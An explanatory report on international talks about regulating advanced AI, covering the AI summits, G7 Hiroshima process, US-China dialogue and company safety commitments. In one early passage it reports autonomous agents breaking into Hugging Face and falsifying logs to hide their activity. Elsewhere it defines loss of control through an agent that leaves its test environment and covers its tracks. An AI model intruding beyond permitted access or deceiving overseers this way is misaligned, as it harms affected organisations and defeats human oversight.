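# International talks between governments on regulating advanced AI: the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and the G7

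## What are governments trying to settle, and where do they meet?

In international talks on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), governments discuss the risks and benefits of the most capable systems and try to agree on how to govern them. The main parties are the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union (EU), China and the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Since 2023 they have met at a series of AI summits, in the G7 and at the United Nations (UN), and the United States and China have also held direct talks. These talks have produced many declarations, several sets of voluntary promises and one treaty, but no worldwide limit on what developers may build.

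Governments disagree about which dangers deserve most attention, how poorer countries should share in the technology, whether developers' duties should be legally binding, and how anyone could tell if a rival was cheating.

### Why AI reaches across borders

Companies in a few countries build the leading models, and people almost everywhere use them over the internet. Song Haitao heads an AI research institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI. At a UN meeting in July 2026, he said the uneven spread of computing infrastructure and leading models leaves developing countries without enough capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards, 王 and 陈 (2026) reported from Geneva in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*. Those countries' governments must decide whether to allow a foreign system in schools and hospitals, but have little means of examining it.

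Harm from AI can also cross borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents, which ran on models from the American company OpenAI, then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

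A country's safety rules also change the incentives of its rivals. Suppose one government requires its developers to spend six months testing every new model. Its companies are delayed, other countries get part of the added safety without the delay, and a rival without the rule gains six months. A government might gladly accept such a rule if its rivals did the same, but still refuse to go first.

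Leaders in both the United States and China reason this way. President Trump had long maintained that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In November 2026 he nonetheless announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be. In China, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a conference in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", rejecting calls to slow down from the heads of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* also reports the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that slowing down puts his company at a real competitive disadvantage.

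Gong Ke, another Chinese specialist at the Hong Kong conference, pointed out that civil aviation has strict safety rules and still innovates, which is a reason to doubt that safety and progress conflict so much. If AI is like aviation, a government gives up less by regulating than the race argument implies. But airlines in rival countries follow common international standards, so the comparison supports shared rules more than it supports one country regulating alone.

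### The terms of the discussion

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems developers build on them. The OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face break-in are an example from 2026. A general-purpose model can write software, translate and answer medical questions, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. Today's frontier models will drop out of the category as better ones appear, which makes the term awkward to write into law.

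Governments sort the severe dangers into two broad kinds. *Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, such as when a criminal uses a model to break into a power company's network. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists the hacking of infrastructure and help with biological weapons among the risks that worry both Washington and Beijing. *Loss of control* is harm from an AI system acting in ways its developers and users did not intend and cannot easily stop. An example would be an agent that leaves its test environment, enters an outside company's computers and covers its tracks.

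A government that finds a foreign AI agent inside its hospital network cannot tell at once whether another state sent it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, warned that neither Washington nor Beijing has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An *incident channel*, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident, would address that gap, but only if the government responsible for sending the warning knew of the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report such incidents.

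*Capacity-building* means helping countries gain the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI, for example by training a health ministry's staff to test a diagnostic model before buying it. For many governments this matters more than safety. The UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before its first AI dialogue in 2026. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Those who chose to write in are not a representative sample, but the ranking fits Song's complaint about the gap in skills.

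*Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For example, inspectors might count the chips in a data centre to check that it stays within a limit on computing power. Talks on AI have so far included little verification. When Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI, neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

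Some governments have also set up an *AI safety institute*, a public body that tests advanced models. Several of these institutes have since changed their names, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute.

### How the talks began

Governments were negotiating about AI several years before chatbots made it a common topic of conversation. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI. It sets out five principles for those who develop and use AI. The first four are that AI systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and treat people fairly, be open enough for users to understand their results, and work securely and safely. The fifth is that those who build or run the systems should answer for how they work. The Recommendation also makes five recommendations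 to governments, on matters such as research, skills and international cooperation.

A month later the text reached the G20, a wider group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, none of them an OECD member. Its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and issued the G20 AI Principles, which they took from the OECD's text. The G20 (2019) "supports" the principles, the half of the text that tells developers and other "stakeholders" how to behave. It only "takes note of" the recommendations, the half that tells governments what to do, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without endorsing them.

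The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) grew out of the International Panel on AI that Canada's Justin Trudeau and France's Emmanuel Macron announced in 2018, and G7 leaders acknowledged the partnership at Biarritz in August 2019, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. It began work on 15 June 2020. Its founding members were the EU and fourteen countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and South Korea, but not China. GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tied its work to human rights and "our shared democratic values". The partnership was set up to bring experts together for research and pilot projects, with a secretariat at the OECD, and had no power to make rules.

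After general-purpose chatbots spread in 2022 and 2023, governments wanted to know what the most capable models could do and who would be responsible for them. International texts had covered safety since 2019, but the early ones treated AI as one broad family of technologies. The OECD changed its definition of an "AI system" in November 2023, partly to take account of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. In May 2024 its members revised the whole Recommendation on AI. OECD's *Evolving with innovation* says the revision focuses more on safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information, and that 47 jurisdictions support it. Newer forums dealt specifically with the most advanced models. The United Kingdom held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which covers voluntary principles, a code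 of conduct and public reporting for AI developers.

### What a promise is worth in law

The documents that come out of these meetings differ greatly in force, and news reports often call all of them "agreements".

A *joint declaration* is a text that all the named governments endorse. It is political and creates no legal duty. A government that ignores it may damage its reputation and lose goodwill, but no court can order it to comply. The G20 AI Principles are an example, and Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* describes them as non-binding.

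A *chair's statement* carries less weight, because the host issues it and the other participants do not commit themselves to it. Hosts use one when they cannot get every delegation to agree on the wording. The chairs of the Tsukuba meeting issued one alongside the joint text (reprinted in Ibaraki Prefecture, 2020). They gave their own "assessment of the broadly shared views" of the trade ministers and recorded that "many" had serious concerns about trade tensions, but did not identify which ministers disagreed.

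In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies also promised to manage severe risks from their models. Whether a company keeps a *voluntary company commitment* like this depends on its own will and on pressure from customers, investors and the press.

A *binding agreement* creates legal duties and can be a treaty or a law. A treaty binds a state only once the treaty has entered into force and the state has consented to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Treaty duties fall on states, so a government normally has to pass or adapt its own laws before a treaty changes what companies must do. Domestic law applies to companies directly, through regulators, courts and fines, but it cannot bind foreign governments. The EU is a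 special case because its AI Act applies in all 27 member states and also covers foreign companies that offer their systems there.

Some understandings between governments are never written down. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions appears in no written statement from their talks. The public knows of it because the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it to the broadcaster CNBC. Without a text, the two sides have no common wording to consult if they later remember the conversation differently.

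A text without legal force can still shape binding rules. The EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use the definition of an AI system from an OECD recommendation, and that definition now helps determine which products fall under binding rules.

### The main forums

| Forum | Members | United States and China | Kind of text | Latest meeting or step, to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
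| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, with companies and researchers | Both have taken part | Joint declarations; voluntary company commitments | New Delhi, February 2026 |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; the EU also takes part | US is a member; China is not | Joint declarations; voluntary principles and code of conduct | Leaders' summit, Évian, June 2026 |
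| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Both have a seat | Co-chairs' summary | Geneva, 6–7 July 2026; next in New York, May 2027 |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Both | Separate statements by each side | First round, September 2026; presidents met in Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; other states may join its AI treaty | US is an observer and took part in the treaty negotiations; China did not | Treaty | Opened the treaty for signature, September 2024 |
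| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both are members | Joint declarations; chair's statements | Leaders' summit, Johannesburg, November 2025 |
| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | 38 OECD members; other countries may endorse its AI principles | US is a member; China is not | Non-binding recommendations; research | Revised its AI principles, May 2024 |

The forums with the widest membership have not produced binding law. The only treaty came from a European organisation that China does not belong to, while the forums that include both Washington and Beijing have produced only political texts that are not legally binding. Part of the reason is that agreement is harder to reach among many countries. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, conceded in Geneva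 that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". The UN's dialogue is slow because it gives every government an equal seat, including those with no AI industry.

Two governments can move faster, though they do not always describe the result the same way. China and the United States held a first round of talks on AI in September 2026, as part of their existing trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month their presidents agreed to continue the talks and create an incident channel. The White House called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China's foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. In early December the Free Press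 Journal still described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear.

Governments also disagree about which forum should lead. When a reporter asked in September whether the talks with Washington would be a sufficient global framework, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

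## What did the AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi agree?

At the four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, governments agreed on broad aims but made few specific promises. One of the most specific was a plan to define thresholds for severe risk, which ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed in Seoul in May 2024. Nine months later, 21 of those countries endorsed a statement in Paris that contains no thresholds. Companies made more detailed promises in Seoul, including one not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below a set limit.

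All the government texts in this table are non-binding joint declarations.

| Summit | Main government text | Endorsed by | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
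| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 86 countries and two international organisations, by India's count; three more countries joined within days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

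### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government, then under Rishi Sunak, called the first summit to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as participants, including all of the G7, China, India, Brazil and three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), but not Russia.

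The Bletchley Declaration is mostly about risk. Its signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and said they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They considered the matter urgent because nobody fully understood what these models could do and investment was speeding up their development. They said that companies building unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities.

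The UK Government (2023) presented the declaration as a world first and stressed that both the United States and China had agreed to it. China made the same modest commitments as the other governments. It agreed to work with them to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" and build a common scientific understanding of those risks. It also agreed to develop its own risk-based policies, while recognising that national approaches may differ, to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and to continue discussions.

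The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which was the closest they came to promising action. Each government could decide for itself what was appropriate. China did not promise to test any model, restrict any Chinese developer or show foreign governments anything.

On the second day, the British hosts brought together a smaller group to discuss safety testing, made up of leaders from the EU and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not included. The outcome, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is only a chair's statement. The same ten countries and the EU were the ones that endorsed the leaders' declaration at the next summit.

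### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met on the second. The hosts added innovation and "inclusivity" to the original theme of safety. Inclusivity meant sharing the benefits of AI more fairly within and between countries.

Governments at the AI Seoul Summit produced three texts, all included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders endorsed the Seoul Declaration, a general statement of aims. They annexed to it a Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety, in which they anticipated a network of AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from a wider group of countries endorsed the longer Ministerial Statement.

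China endorsed none of the three texts, and none of them explains why. Beijing might well have objected to two parts of the leaders' declaration, the call to "protect and promote democratic values" and the support for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Neither is in the Ministerial Statement, however, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list, which includes Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed at Bletchley.

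The ministers described the dangers more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, make or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or prone to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They also accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of risky models developed in their own countries.

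### What the companies promised in Seoul

The two host governments also obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, signed although the Chinese government joined none of the Seoul texts. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

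Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would manage severe risks. The commitments have eight numbered clauses, which are in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy from an archive of AI policy documents:

- Clause I: Companies will assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should take account of tests by independent evaluators and by their home governments where appropriate.
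- Clause II: They will set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close each model comes to them. They should take advice from trusted outsiders, explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples.
- Clause III: They will explain how they intend to keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before release.
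- Clause IV: They will set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and will go on developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- Clause V: They will keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four clauses.
- Clause VI: They will keep to the first five clauses, and assign staff, responsibilities and enough resources to the task.
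- Clause VII: They will publish how they are carrying all this out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments.
- Clause VIII: They will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models and checking that they follow their own frameworks.

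Clause IV is the most demanding for companies because it covers development as well as release. To comply, a company might have to abandon a model halfway through training, after spending a great deal on it.

But the company also decides for itself whether it has kept its promise. Suppose a developer decides that a model crosses its risk threshold if it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that the model can do this, the developer can add a filter that blocks such questions. If its own staff then conclude that the filter brings the risk back below the threshold, the developer can release the model without breaking its promise. The commitments do not allow a government or an independent tester to overrule that judgement. A company may also change its approach later, provided it explains the change in public.

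Still, the companies accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A framework that promised only to avoid "unacceptable" harm would not meet that standard, because no one could tell when the company had broken that promise.

Some supporters quoted in the British government's announcement pointed out gaps in the commitments. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre on long-term AI, wanted thresholds to be compatible across companies and countries. The commitments do not require this, so the 16 companies could each set a different threshold.

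### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries, and put much more weight on public benefit. The priorities in the summit statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, include wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and environmental sustainability. France also wanted investment, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the following years, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

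Safety takes up one short paragraph. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and said they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Published counts of the signatories differ. The Canadian list has 60: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Some news reports gave the total as 60 countries, and CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, which leaves only 57 different countries. It also includes organisations such as UNESCO and the developer platform Hugging Face. Timing may explain some of the variation. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the French presidency said more countries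 could sign in the hours after the event.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The British government said it agreed with much of the text. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

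Not everyone accepted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Others suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied this and said the decision was about Britain's national interest. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

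The British complaint fits the text of the Paris statement. Digital Watch's copy begins with a note that the statement covers only civil uses of AI, but the earlier summits took the same approach, so that limit cannot explain Britain's refusal to sign. The bigger difference is that the Paris statement left out cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control, which were all in the declaration Britain signed at Bletchley. Birtwistle may have found nothing to object to in the statement because Britain was objecting to these omissions.

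The United States gave no official reason for refusing. CSIS reports that the American side disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is better evidence of the administration's thinking. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and wanted growth to come before safety. If those were its reasons for refusing, the United States had nearly the opposite complaint to Britain, which wanted firmer answers on governance and security.

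Four other Bletchley signatories are missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Their absence drew far less attention, and it does not show that they refused to sign.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and made spreading AI's benefits its main theme. The declaration opens with a Sanskrit principle meaning "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and its signatories say that the promise of AI is best realised when all of humanity shares in it, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part and at least 20 heads of state and government attended.

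India announced on 21 February that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these were 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The two organisations are probably the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, since The Pioneer lists both as endorsers. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

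The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration's endorsers include the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia. The declaration is the first main summit text since Bletchley that the United States, the United Kingdom and China have all endorsed.

The declaration covers safety in a section on "secure and trusted AI", one of seven pillars that the Indian hosts called *chakras*. The others cover access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, science, social empowerment, skills, and resilient and efficient systems. Catastrophic harm and loss of control, which were central at Bletchley, do not appear in any of the seven headings.

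The United States endorsed the declaration but still opposed international oversight. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the US delegation, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He urged other countries to build their own AI systems on American technology, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from the American research institute Brookings, reasonably suggests that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while still opposing formal global structures. On that reading, the United States could sign in New Delhi because the declaration required nothing of it.

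### One promise through four summits

A threshold for severe risk is a limit that governments set before any model reaches it. For instance, they might agree that companies must add certain safeguards before releasing a model that could help an untrained person produce a nerve agent. Developers would then know the rule in advance, and governments would not have to argue about each new model from the beginning.

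The Bletchley Declaration says that governments might make "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances", which leaves each country to sort dangers in its own way. It also mentions "appropriate evaluation metrics", meaning ways to measure what a model can do, but it does not use the word "threshold".

In Seoul, the ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to "identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready "for consideration in advance of the AI Action Summit in France". This was an advance on national categories, but a cautious one, because the ministers had only an "ambition" to develop proposals that others would then consider. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described it more boldly, saying that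 countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

The Paris summit was the deadline, but its statement contains no thresholds, no proposals for any and no new date. On this subject, the signatories only "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which most naturally refers to the companies' promises in Seoul to define the limits. Less than a year earlier, governments had planned to do this themselves. At New Delhi, the heading closest to this subject was "secure and trusted AI".

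The plan lost important supporters when Sunak's government left office in July 2024 and the Biden administration left in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Their departures may have weakened the plan, but they do not explain why the 21 other countries that had endorsed it in Seoul accepted a text that left it out.

Thresholds did survive in the companies' own safety policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that every company policy it studied used thresholds based on what a model can do. The policies covered risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The companies promise stronger protection against theft and more safeguards on use as a model approaches one of these thresholds. The Seoul summit was not solely responsible for these policies,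 since some companies already had them. OpenAI, for example, adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023.

Private thresholds are better than none, but they do not do what the ministers intended. A government worried about a foreign model can read the developer's policy to see what thresholds it set, but has no agreed standard for arguing that they are wrong.

### Did the summits move from safety to investment?

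The summits' change of direction is clear from their names, which went from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit to AI Impact Summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week in New Delhi as stronger on investment than on binding commitments. According to NewsX, Vaishnaw said India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment. Brookings also saw the agenda moving from AI safety towards the spread and use of the technology.

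At Bletchley, governments said it was especially urgent to understand the risks of frontier AI and act on them. The later summit texts give those risks less space, and critics object that this happened as models were becoming more capable. The American government wanted the change. In New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) recalled with approval in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vance had tried in Paris to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

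In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI praised the summit for moving away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability, inclusion and the future of work. These broader topics give governments without frontier developers more reason to attend and to sign.

The numbers seem to support this, since 28 countries backed the main text at Bletchley, 58 in Paris and 86 in New Delhi. But each host decides whom to invite, and Britain convened a fairly small group to discuss a narrow subject, so the Bletchley figure does not show that other countries were unwilling to talk about safety. A declaration is also easier to sign when it requires less. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reports attendees saying that the New Delhi summit was open to far more people than earlier ones, but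 that fewer of the top officials and executives who make policy were there.

The first summits covered more than danger. The Bletchley signatories wrote about health, education and the needs of developing countries, and safety was one of three themes in Seoul. The ministers in Seoul tried to combine work on severe risk with development, and almost as many countries backed their statement as had backed the Bletchley Declaration. Later hosts could therefore have widened the agenda without dropping the thresholds.

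Switzerland is to host the next summit. Its government joined the plan for thresholds in Seoul and later endorsed the Paris statement, which did not include them. The Seoul deadline passed in February 2025 and the Paris signatories did not set another, so the Swiss hosts or another government would have to revive the plan.

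## What has the G7 built?

Since 2023 the G7 has used its annual meetings to build a voluntary reporting system for AI developers. Developers answer a public questionnaire about how they manage the risks of their systems, and 31 organisations had answered the current version by October 2026. The questions draw on principles and a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In 2026 France tried to add a group of senior officials who would assess the most capable models and share warnings about incidents, but the United States refused to support it.

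### How the G7 works

The G7's members take turns holding the presidency for a year. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The country holding the presidency picks the priorities, hosts the leaders' summit and the ministers' meetings, and prepares the first drafts of their texts. The EU takes part but does not hold the presidency.

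The G7 has no founding treaty, headquarters or secretariat. It also has no formal powers, and its members mainly use it to coordinate policy and exchange views, as B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) explains. Its work is split into separate tracks, with one for finance ministers and central bankers, another for foreign ministers and a third for digital ministers. Because the group has no staff of its own, it can easily drop a project when the presidency changes hands. The Hiroshima AI Process has survived partly because later presidencies added to it, and partly because the OECD, which has permanent staff, looks after the reporting system.

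G7 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a joint declaration, though the presidency can still publish a chair's statement. The American government's consent matters most on frontier AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and the other six governments have much less power over what those companies do before releasing a model.

### From principles to a questionnaire

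G7 leaders launched the process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, they issued a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, both addressed to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The two texts make the same eleven points, and the code adds detail on how to carry them out. Developers should:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before its release.
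2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and patterns of misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish what the system can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share information responsibly and report incidents, including to governments and other developers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing the organisation's AI work and managing its risks.
6. Invest in security against intruders, hackers and disloyal insiders.
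7. Develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks to society, safety and security.
9. Give priority to systems that help with the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change, health and education.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Take suitable care over the data they use, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

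Under the first point of the code, developers should combine their own tests with independent ones. The code mentions red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and lists dangers to look for, including models that help with weapons or copy themselves. In December 2023 ministers extended the principles to everyone involved with advanced AI, including users, and added a twelfth on trustworthy and responsible use.

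The principles also say that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights. The text gives no measure of a "substantial" risk, although the wording sounds like a ban. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul the following year went further by promising to define their limits in advance. The G7 governments also left each jurisdiction free to apply the principles in its own way, so the EU could write similar duties into law while the United States relied on companies' promises, and both could say they supported the same code.

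The public could not tell from the code alone who was following it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 therefore developed a reporting framework with the OECD, which began operating in February 2025. Organisations fill in a questionnaire about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. The original questionnaire had seven parts: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, internal governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society.

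In answer to one question in the first part, organisations describe in their own words how they define and classify different types of AI risk, including those they would consider unreasonable. One company might write that it treats serious help with a biological weapon as an unreasonable risk, that its staff test for this before every release, and that a particular committee can stop the release. Another might write only that it follows a risk-based approach in line with international best practice. Both answers would count equally in the published total, but a customer or regulator could check only the first.

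The framework does not assign an inspector to check whether answers are true. Its main advantage is that all companies answer the same questions, so readers can compare their answers. Outsiders may find even that comparison difficult. In December 2025 the industry and digital ministers of the G7 (2025) encouraged the OECD to provide guidance that would help people "easily understand the published reports".

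Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese, gave the first published answers to the questionnaire in April 2025. By 2 October 2026, 31 organisations had answered a revised version, again including seven from Japan, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. All of the net growth therefore came from outside Japan, which started the process. The two totals are for different versions, so they do not show how many of the first nineteen answered again.

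In May 2026, Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reported that 56 new companies, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon, had joined the Hiroshima process at a ministers' meeting in Paris. Joining may only mean promising to report, in which case many of the 56 had not published answers by October. The figure of 31 is a better measure of how widely developers use the system, because it counts published answers.

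Governments outside the G7 can support the process through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began in May 2024 and had 69 countries and the EU as members in August 2026. A Partners' Community of companies and other organisations, with 52 members in October, supports the group's work. Friends endorse the spirit of the process but do not have to make their developers answer the questionnaire. 春夏冬 points out that a bigger Friends Group will not by itself produce more reports. Its size shows that many governments are comfortable with the G7's voluntary approach.

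### Growth in 2025, security in 2026

Canada's presidency in 2025 focused on the economic uses of AI. G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity at their Kananaskis summit in June. *G7 France*, a book on the 2026 summit, credits the Kananaskis meeting with new working groups on digital technology and with making quantum technology a strategic priority of the G7 for the first time.

The ministers continued in the same direction in Montréal on 9 December 2025. Much of their declaration's section on AI, "Artificial Intelligence for Growth", is about helping businesses, especially small ones, adopt the technology. They also reported on a new G7 AI Network of officials who lead AI work in the public sector. The network had held "rapid solution labs" and was developing a catalogue of AI tools that governments could share.

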